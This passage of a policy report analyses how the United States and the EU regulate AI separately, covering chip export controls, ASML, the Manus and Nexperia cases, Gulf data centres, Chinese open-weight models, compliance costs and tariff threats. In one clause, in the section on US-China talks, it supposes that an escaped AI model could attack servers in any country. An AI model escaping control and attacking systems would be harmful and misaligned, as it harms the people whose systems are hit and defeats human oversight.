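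The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the US rules on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

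Commerce controls the delivery of the chips and any later change in who uses them, so it does not have to treat each online session as an export. This avoids the dispute over whether using a computer remotely counts as an export, which complicated the June order against Anthropic.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of chip speed, for one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about a year to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, they had about three times the limit.

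The rule applies equally to data centres in Frankfurt and Malaysia, so the United States closed this gap, at least on paper, without asking the EU. It could have tried to do so years earlier.

### Chipmaking machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. American and Dutch policy differed over the next best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can still produce fairly advanced chips.

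The United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022. Dutch export rules for the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines took effect in September 2023, and the toolmaker ASML could still deliver some of them until the end of that year, so Chinese chipmakers had more than a year to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, according to the company's annual reports.

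Only part of that growth counts as exploitation. ASML said it was catching up on old orders, and many of the machines were for making simpler chips, which neither government was trying to stop. But the House of Representatives' select committee on China found in October 2025 that inconsistent American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let non-American toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. Because Japan's rules also differed, a rule shared only by the United States and the EU would have left a gap.

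The United States could arguably have closed this gap alone too. One of its rules lets it control foreign goods made with American technology, and the Biden administration reportedly proposed using it against the Netherlands. But that would have meant overriding an ally's law, so divergence is still the fairer explanation. The Netherlands took over licensing for two older ASML models in September 2024, which brought the two lists closer together.

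The Dutch also have a complaint about export licences. According to Calcara and Meyers, the US government regularly gave them to some American toolmakers while the Dutch government was applying strict controls to ASML. Some European policymakers suspected that the real aim was to help ASML's American competitors. Giambertoni considers the controls necessary but warns that they threaten the revenue that funds ASML's research, which American AI hardware also depends on.

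### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as research with little human input. In the spring of 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in its parent company, Butterfly Effect, which was registered in the Cayman Islands but had most of its staff in China. The US Treasury asked whether the deal broke the outbound investment rule. Manus moved to Singapore that summer.

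Accounts differ on why Manus moved. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that the company moved almost immediately after the Treasury's questions. In Axios's *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* (2026), a source says Benchmark invested on the understanding that the roughly 100 employees in China would relocate. Both could be true, since pressure may have sped up a move that was already planned.

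Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency banned the purchase and told the parties to unwind it. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI. Zhou explains that Chinese officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data come from, so Manus's move to Singapore did not protect it.

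Meta did not contest the decision. The separation forced Manus to delete some user data in August, with 12 days' notice, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026). In October, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent also investing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) puts the company's value at about twice what Meta had agreed to pay.

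Manus benefited from an unclear American rule, which left doubt about whether a company with a legal seat in the Cayman Islands, Chinese engineers and plans to leave China counted as Chinese. The EU would have had the same problem if it had copied the rule in 2025. The Treasury's October proposal to look at where a company does its main business addresses the problem without the EU. China did more than either Western government to close this route.

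Other companies have noticed the crackdown on Manus. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot AI and StepFun, two Chinese model developers, were considering giving up their overseas holding structures. An adviser quoted in the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?* expects founders to leave China earlier, while their companies are still too small to attract attention.

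### Nexperia and the car factories

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, which carmakers need in huge numbers. Its case shows how a dispute over Chinese ownership can start on one side of the Atlantic and hurt both, although the company has nothing to do with frontier models.

The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its restricted list in December 2024. According to Dutch court documents, American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the restrictions. On 29 September the US government extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's main decisions, because it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe.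 A court in Amsterdam then suspended him.

The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. Calcara and Meyers think the pressure mattered, though they accept there were other reasons. The government left Wingtech's ownership in place, but Calcara and Meyers describe the intervention as an order to sell the plant.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers in Europe and North America warned of shortages, and Honda cut production at its North American plants. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and the United States then suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. China began allowing exports again. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling this a gesture of goodwill.

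China gained from this episode by showing that it could stop car factories within weeks. Its power came from the plant in Dongguan, which no US-EU rule would have moved. A joint plan might still have helped, because the two governments could have found other packaging plants first, and the Dutch would have been less exposed if they had known that the United States might drop its own rule a month later. The case therefore partly supports the claim that third countries exploit US-EU differences, though the missing agreement was about timing and supplies rather than the content of a law.

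### Gulf capital and data centres

Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but need American chips. Their companies got them by bargaining with the United States, and European rules had little to do with it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration had already dropped Biden's AI diffusion rule, which would have capped exports to both countries. As part of a 2024 deal with Microsoft, G42 had also promised to remove Chinese equipment.

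EU member states compete for Gulf money. In February 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised France €30 billion to €50 billion for an AI data centre campus, and it has signed more AI agreements with individual member states than most other partners have. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026) warn in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* that control over foreign-financed data centres depends on the terms each member state negotiates. A fund that dislikes one country's conditions can approach another. Common EU-wide minimum conditions would do more to limit this than an agreement with the United States.

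Gulf investors also provide less of the foreign capital for Europe's new AI data centres than headlines suggest. Blablová and colleagues find that Americans provide the largest share, followed by investors from Japan and Canada.

Proving exploitation would require a case in which the United States refused a Gulf investor on security grounds and the investor then got the same technology in Europe, or the reverse. No such case seems to be public, though separate screening makes one possible.

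### Chinese open-weight models

A report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

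Chinese developers do gain users and influence this way. A joint US-EU ban on their models would deny them some of that, so the claim passes the strict test in a literal sense. But they have hardly any difference between American and European law to exploit, because neither side generally stops a private company from downloading and running a Chinese model. The companies in the House report are American customers that made a commercial choice under American law.

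The reasons for that choice would also remain under a common safety rule. A start-up that pays a tenth as much for a model that does the job will keep using it unless the law forbids it or a Western developer offers something comparable. The chairs' proposal to support American open models is therefore probably more useful than their proposed ban, which would cover only a small part of the market.

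A real gap could open if Congress adopted the ban and the EU did not. An American defence contractor would then have to find out whether its suppliers in Germany had built their software on a Chinese model. Conversely, if the Commission ordered a Chinese developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, companies in the United States could keep running it. In practice, so could anyone in Europe who already had a copy.

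The June order against Anthropic may also have helped Chinese developers in Europe, because it gave companies there a reason to keep a model that nobody could switch off. If so, those developers benefited from a transatlantic dispute rather than from a difference between US and EU law.

### Talks between the United States and China

China also competes over who sets the rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries. A country that joined could take Chinese technology and training while still working with the United States and the EU. Under the State Department's draft letter of August 2026, countries would have to choose between the two camps. A joint US-EU rule requiring the same choice would stop countries from benefiting from both, but it could also push some of them towards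 China, which sets no comparable condition for membership.

A deal between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, would affect Europe more. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America.

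The EU is not part of this dialogue. A channel between the United States and China for sharing information about AI incidents could still benefit Europeans, since an escaped model can attack a server in any country. But the EU would depend on the Americans to pass on what they learned. The AI Office also has incident reports that could be useful in such a channel.

The October 2025 truce between the United States and China is the best evidence that separate talks can harm Europe. China had responded to the American rule on subsidiaries by restricting rare earth exports to many countries, including European ones. The two countries then agreed to suspend both measures. European companies had suffered from the dispute, but their governments had no part in settling it.

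China exploited a division in this case only in the sense that it dealt with the stronger party alone, and the United States chose to negotiate that way. A common export control list would not have prevented this, because either side could still have suspended its part of the list. Only a promise to consult each other before making such a deal would have helped, if the United States had kept it.

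### The view from Malaysia and Singapore

Governments in Southeast Asia describe their policy as ordinary business with several partners. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says the country leans towards neither China nor the United States, though he finds China generally easier to deal with. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026) reports that Malaysia also plans to charge foreign investors who want help protecting their supply chains, which Anwar described as "getting smart as a business".

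The November rule tests this approach by requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. His ministry was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips and planned to notify 117 approved projects once the United States explained its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). But on 1 December Anwar accepted the rule only for American companies and rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

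His position is reasonable for a country that did not write the rule and wants investment from everyone. It may not last, because the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Singapore has more reason than most countries to worry about its reputation. China accounted for just over half of business spending on operations there in 2025, up from 15% the year before, the Financial Times reports. Former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong said in 2024 that Chinese companies were welcome if they were open about their origins. After Meta bought Manus, Andre Low, an opposition member of parliament, complained that the company had taken advantage of Singapore and then cast it aside, which would put Singapore among those exploited.

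European countries also work with partners on several sides. Blablová and colleagues map AI cooperation between the EU and 12 partners, including the United States, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Some German carmakers have formed joint ventures with Chinese firms to build AI for the cars they sell in China. The carmakers want access to customers and engineers, which is roughly what Malaysia wants from the data centres it hosts.

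## What does acting separately cost, and why do both sides still do it?

Nobody has measured what it costs the United States and the EU to regulate AI separately. The figures in the debate mostly measure the cost of regulation itself, which companies would still pay if both sides had the same rules. The extra cost of having different rules is probably tiny for a large developer but noticeable for a small one. Both sides accept it because acting alone has advantages and each hopes the other will eventually give way.

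| Cost | Who mainly bears it | Best available figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated compliance | Developers that sell on both sides, above all small ones | 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model | One set of rules, not the difference between two |
| Late or missing products | European users and businesses | Delays of 4 to 18 months in three well-known cases | Mostly stricter European rules |
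| Lost trade in data | Exporters, above all of services | 0.94% of world GDP | A split between rival blocs, with Europe and North America in the same one |
| Weaker bargaining power | Mostly the EU | None | |

### What compliance costs

Complying with the AI Act could add 17% to the cost of developing an AI system, or cost up to €400,000, according to two figures often cited in arguments about the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies get around the Act, uses both. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues and the €400,000 to a 2024 publication by Koh and colleagues.

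The 17% estimate was made three years before the Act. It applies to high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to a developer that would otherwise do none of the required testing and paperwork. The typical system in the calculation cost about €170,000, so 17% is about €29,000. The estimate is not a useful guide to compliance costs for a frontier model, which costs thousands of times more than that system.

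For large models, a better starting point is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules. It estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft then under discussion, an article proposed by the European Parliament. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries (€362,500), an outside evaluation (€101,162), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs 33 times the investment, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much, so the share falls to 0.07%.

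These are rough estimates, as The Future Society admits. They leave out fines and the cost of a delayed release, and the final Act differs from the draft. They also cover only one set of rules. To estimate the cost of two, we can assume that the second set would cost the same on its own but that the developer could reuse 70% of its work from the first. The 70% doesn't come from a study, but the overlap between the Code of Practice and California's SB 53 makes it plausible.

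| Illustrative | Small developer (10^24 FLOP) | Large developer (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Complying with one set of rules | €824,000 (1.34%) | €1,414,000 (0.07%) |
| Extra cost of a second set | €247,000 (0.4%) | €424,000 (0.02%) |

The difference between the rules is about 19 times as heavy a burden for the small developer, but €247,000 is unlikely to deter anyone from building a €61 million model. The small developer also avoids most of the burden because its model falls below the compute thresholds in both the AI Act and SB 53.

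Fixed costs are a bigger burden for companies that sell high-risk systems. The Future Society cites the Commission's 2021 estimate that a quality management system costs roughly €330,000. That is more than 16% of yearly revenue for a start-up with revenue of €2 million, but less than 0.02% for a company with €2 billion. The United States has no federal requirement to have such a system, so companies don't pay to meet two sets of rules. A common rule would therefore save the start-up money only if it were laxer than the European one.

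The GDPR provides some evidence that fixed costs favour large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became more concentrated. This concentration is also an effect of regulation, and it would probably have been larger if the United States had passed the same law.

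### Products that arrive late

Google opened its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, to Americans in March 2023 and to the EU in July. Apple released its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 and on European ones about five months later. Meta launched its AI assistant in the US in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. Meta also refused to license its Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU.

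None of the three delays came from the AI Act. Irish data protection officials had raised questions about Google's and Meta's products, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached European customers on its release day in June 2026, ten months after the AI Act's duties for such models began, and the US government caused the interruption that followed.

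European businesses lose some productivity while they wait, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how much. Coordination might not prevent much of the loss, because if the United States had adopted the European rules, Americans would have had to wait as well. The wait also sometimes benefits users. For example, Google gave them more control over their data before it launched Bard in the EU.

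### What the data models measure

The most ambitious estimate for data comes from *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The report draws on an online survey of companies from spring 2022, which received 85 complete responses from 32 economies. It also uses trade statistics to estimate how much stricter digital rules reduce trade. By that estimate, a country that starts to require case-by-case permission for data transfers adds about 12% to the cost of exporting data and information services, but less than 2% for computer equipment. The report then uses both sets of results in a model of the world economy.

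Unlike most earlier work, the model counts a benefit of regulation: people buy more from abroad when they trust that their data is safe.

| Scenario | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Every country drops its rules on data transfers | −0.91% | −2.12% |
| Every country allows transfers with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% |
| Rival blocs require case-by-case permission for transfers to each other | −0.94% | −1.76% |
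| Every country requires case-by-case permission for all transfers | −4.53% | −8.45% |

The loss of 0.94%, which the report's summary rounds up to "more than 1%", is mainly the cost of a split with an Eastern bloc, because the model puts Europe and North America in the same Western bloc and data moves between them as before. Europe loses about 6% of its GDP in the scenario where every country closes up. That scenario includes a break between the EU and the United States along with every other break, so a purely transatlantic one would presumably cost Europe less, though the economists don't say how much.

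The questionnaire gives a better indication of what today's differences cost. American law mostly lets companies send personal data abroad and holds them responsible afterwards, while EU law requires destinations or contracts to be approved in advance. Companies guessed that American-style rules raise their data management costs by 9.5% and European-style rules by nearly 11%. They expected the extra trust to raise sales by 13.5% and 12.5% respectively. A third could not give an estimate, and the group was small and self-selected, so this is weak evidence, but the gap between the two approaches looks modest. The model does not cover the risk that a court will suddenly annul the Data Privacy Framework, which may well cost companies more than the everyday difference in rules.

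### Bargaining apart

*A Transatlantic Economic Reset*, an opinion piece from the German Marshall Fund, warns that incompatible technology systems would cede "global standard-setting to Beijing". It gives no figures, and any would be hard to produce. The EU has more to lose, because it depends more on the United States than the United States does on it.

Kumar and Chhangani (2025), in *The summer of AI Action Plans*, count about 40 large American foundation models in 2025, about 15 Chinese ones and about three from the EU. They also cite an estimate that the three big American cloud companies power about 70% of European digital services. Calcara and Meyers put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4%, but note that Europe has leverage in chipmaking through ASML, the Belgian research centre IMEC, and the German companies that supply ASML's lenses and lasers. Europe struggles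 to get 27 governments to use that leverage together.

The EU's purchase and investment promises in the 2025 trade statement show what weak bargaining can look like. They are a poor measure of the cost of weak bargaining, though, because European data centres would have bought many of the American chips anyway.

Acting separately also hurts the United States. It wants to export its AI systems widely without letting chips and model weights leak to China, and it cannot monitor every data centre alone. Calcara and Meyers argue that allies could take on part of the monitoring. Each time the US government acts without consulting its allies, it gives European customers another reason to look for other suppliers.

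### What each side gains by acting alone

Separate rules let governments learn from each other. Europeans have been able to watch the US Treasury try compute thresholds for outbound investment and then propose to drop them. Americans can find out whether mandatory Model Reports reveal dangers that voluntary testing misses. But this works only if someone compares the results. The EU and California define a reportable incident so differently that comparing their incident counts will be little help in judging whose rules work better. Shared definitions would help governments learn more from each other's laws.

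Deciding separately also limits the harm from one side's mistake. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. An American drug official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it, which spared the United States most of the harm. A joint approval based on the German view would have exposed American families as well. But because of the same caution, American patients later waited years longer than British patients for some useful heart drugs.

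A second regulator can catch flaws that the first misses. If each of two regulators misses a dangerous flaw in a model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A single joint regulator of the same quality would miss it 20% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because both would rely on similar tests and on the same information from the developer. Americans also gain nothing if the AI Office finds the flaw but does not tell CAISI.

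The third advantage is speed. The White House needed about two months for its voluntary framework, and the EU would still have no AI Act if it had waited for Congress. But joint action isn't always slow, as the export controls on Russia in 2022 showed. The two sides later drew up a common list of the goods that mattered most to Russia's arms industry.

### Does Europe's law spread by itself?

European officials have another reason not to wait for an agreement, which is that EU rules can spread without one. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect." A company that finds the EU market too large to give up, and one product cheaper to make than two, will apply the strictest rule everywhere. Foreign legislators may then copy that rule, partly because their own companies already follow it.

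Companies sometimes apply EU rules worldwide. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. Apple switched its iPhones to USB-C charging in every market in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline. A Safety and Security Framework written for the AI Office normally covers a model wherever people use it, since developers rarely train a separate model for Europe.

The evidence for AI is mixed, however. Software is easier to vary by country than a charging port. Apple and Meta could hold back features in Europe, and a developer can add a safeguard or a label for European users only. Influence also appears to run in several directions. The big developers had safety frameworks before the AI Act required them, so the EU partly codified existing practice. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, uses a compute threshold as the AI Act does, but sets it at 10^26 FLOP, the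 same figure used by California and President Biden's revoked order.

The effect is probably strongest for work that a company does once per model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and securing its weights. It should be weakest for anything a company can switch on and off by country. The spread of a rule is a success for the EU but not necessarily for everyone else, because a bad rule can spread the same way. The hope that American companies may follow EU rules anyway also makes Europeans less willing to compromise on them.

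### Why agreement fails even where both would gain

Two small examples from game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, help explain this. The numbers are illustrative. In each cell, the first number shows how well the United States does in a year, and the second shows how well the EU does.

On safety standards, assume that both sides would benefit from a common rule but each prefers its own.

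| Safety standards (US, EU) | EU applies the European rule | EU applies the American rule |
|---|---|---|
| **US applies the European rule** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **US applies the American rule** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

Each side now applies its own rule and gets 1 a year. Either could get 2 by adopting the other's rule, but it would get 3 if the other side moved instead, so each has a reason to wait. Over ten years, the United States gets 20 if it gives way immediately. If it holds out for *w* years and then wins, it gets *w* + 3(10 − *w*), or 30 − 2*w*, which is more than 20 if *w* is less than five. An American official who expects the EU to give in in less than five years should therefore hold out. A European official can make the same calculation about the United States, so both sides can wait for a long time.

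The two sides can resolve this by finding a rule that neither regards as the other's, such as a test method from the international network of evaluation institutes. Once both used it, neither would gain by leaving, so it would need little enforcement. But the table applies only if the US government wants a common rule. Some officials in the Trump administration seem to prefer no binding rule to a shared one. If their view prevails, the two sides can still share test methods, but they have no deal to make on safety law.

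Investment control is different because each side would like the restrictions to fall on the other's investors. If American funds are barred from investing in a Chinese AI company but European funds are not, the European funds get the deal.

| Investment control (US, EU) | EU restricts | EU does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **US restricts** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US does not restrict** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

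The United States and the EU each score 4 if both restrict and 2 if neither does. But each scores one point more by not restricting, whatever the other does, so neither will restrict if each considers only its own score.

In reality the United States did restrict, which suggests it values the restriction even when it acts alone. If its result in that case is 3 instead of 1, it will restrict while the EU stays out, which is roughly the current situation. The EU then gets 5 and would get only 4 if it joined. To get a European law, the US government would have to offer something in return, or convince Europeans that Chinese military AI threatens them enough to change how they value the outcomes. Threatening to punish them would also change their results, but the United States would lose goodwill elsewhere.

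The Dutch have already experienced the bad outcome in this table, when they restricted ASML's exports while some American toolmakers kept getting export licences. A government with that experience will want proof that its partner is keeping to the agreement.

### Tariffs as an answer to European law

Since 2025 the US government has treated European digital rules as a trade dispute. Days after the joint trade statement of August 2025, Trump threatened to impose "substantial additional tariffs" and limits on American chip exports on countries that tax or regulate technology companies, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*.

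That December, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) promised to use "every tool at its disposal" against what it called discrimination, Fortune (2025) reported. USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named possible targets, including Spotify, DHL and SAP. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* also lists Mistral. The US government was thus prepared to penalize Europe's leading AI developer over rules that have little to do with AI.

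Talks followed, and in April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the US government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes him. It was published by ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies. The paper sets out how, if the talks fail, the US government could use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs after its own investigation into another country's trade practices.

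On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day and promised that the penalties would be "entirely" reversed. Trump has also threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

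Five of the six companies that the DMA first covered are American, so the American complaint has some basis. But the sixth is TikTok's Chinese owner, so Trump's claim that Chinese companies get a "complete pass" is wrong. The EU also publishes its reasons for the fines, and companies can appeal them, though Trump says they come "without explanation".

The dispute has mostly not involved the AI Act, but it easily could, because a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would look much like the fine on Google. The threats also make voluntary compromise harder. If the Commission now softened a duty on frontier models for technical reasons, critics in Parliament would say it had given in to Trump. American negotiators have little reason to make concessions for a change they hope to get with tariffs.

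A new president might not end the pressure. Members of Congress also asked for a Section 301 investigation in July, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. DW notes that successive administrations have objected to European technology rules for more than a decade.

### Unpredictable policy and different interests in China

In April 2026, Calcara and Meyers, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, named three obstacles to closer cooperation. Events since then have tested each of them.

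The first is that US policy is unpredictable. They see American export controls as pulled between keeping technology from rivals, helping American industry and striking deals, so the US government can treat the same chip as a security risk in April and an export success in July. A European government that copies an American control doesn't know which purpose it is serving. The June order against Anthropic and the later proposal to replace the outbound investment rule have strengthened this point.

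The second reason is that Europeans disagree about China. The US government openly calls China a threat, whereas European governments differ in how they weigh that threat against their factories and exports. Some members have declared that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. Kumar and Chhangani add that the EU depends on America for models and cloud services and on China for minerals and parts. About half of the euro area manufacturers that buy critical inputs from China told the European Central Bank that they were exposed to supply-chain risk. A tough common line would therefore cost Europe more than the United States in some industries. The EU's entry into Pax Silica in June shows that members can agree on a non-binding text, but a ban on sales or investment would be much harder to agree on.

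The third is that the US government gives little weight to its allies' interests. Calcara and Meyers trace this to the Biden administration but think that it has got worse and that the government now treats allies mainly as "export destinations". They conclude that Europe will get concessions only by making itself harder to replace in the supply chain. Giambertoni, writing for an American audience, similarly calls European doubts about depending on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. The footnote on "super intelligence" in the San Francisco Declaration is a small counterexample, since the US accommodated a European legal concern there.

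### Would a deal outlast an election?

The 2025 trade deal is the best recent test of US-EU coordination, and it is not encouraging. According to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the deal's European terms expire in December 2029, eleven months after the next president takes office. They can also be suspended if the United States does not carry out its part by the end of 2026.

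The US Supreme Court has struck down the tariffs the bargain rested on, and the administration is rebuilding them on other legal grounds. In a case separate from the digital dispute, USTR (2026) found on 25 November 2026 that 14 economies burden American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed rate for the EU is 15%, the ceiling in the 2025 deal, according to *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A hearing will follow on 25 January 2027. The administration can say it is keeping to the agreed ceiling, but Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, called the findings "absurd".

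Ron Wyden, the Democrat who will lead the Senate Finance Committee from January, has promised to use every available means to end what he calls Trump's tariff chaos. That gives Europeans a reason to wait for a better offer, although Trump can veto any bill. Americans who dislike the AI Act also have a reason to wait, because the EU has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems once.

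Doubt about the future matters most for investment control, where each side is tempted to cheat. In the table above, a government that breaks a joint restriction gains one point that year (5 instead of 4), then loses two points (2 instead of 4) in each later year in which the deal would otherwise have survived. If the chance of survival is *p* each year, the expected loss is 2*p* + 2*p*² + 2*p*³ + …, or 2*p*/(1 − *p*). This is larger than the one-point gain, and so makes keeping the promise worthwhile, only if *p* is above one third. The exact threshold depends on the table's invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, a government gains more by breaking the deal first when it has less trust that the deal will last.

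A shared test method would be much less risky than a European ban on investment in Chinese AI. If a new US president abandoned the method, European officials would lose some convenience but could keep using it. An investment ban would take years to pass and perhaps as long to repeal, so European funds could still be bound by it after American funds were free to invest again.
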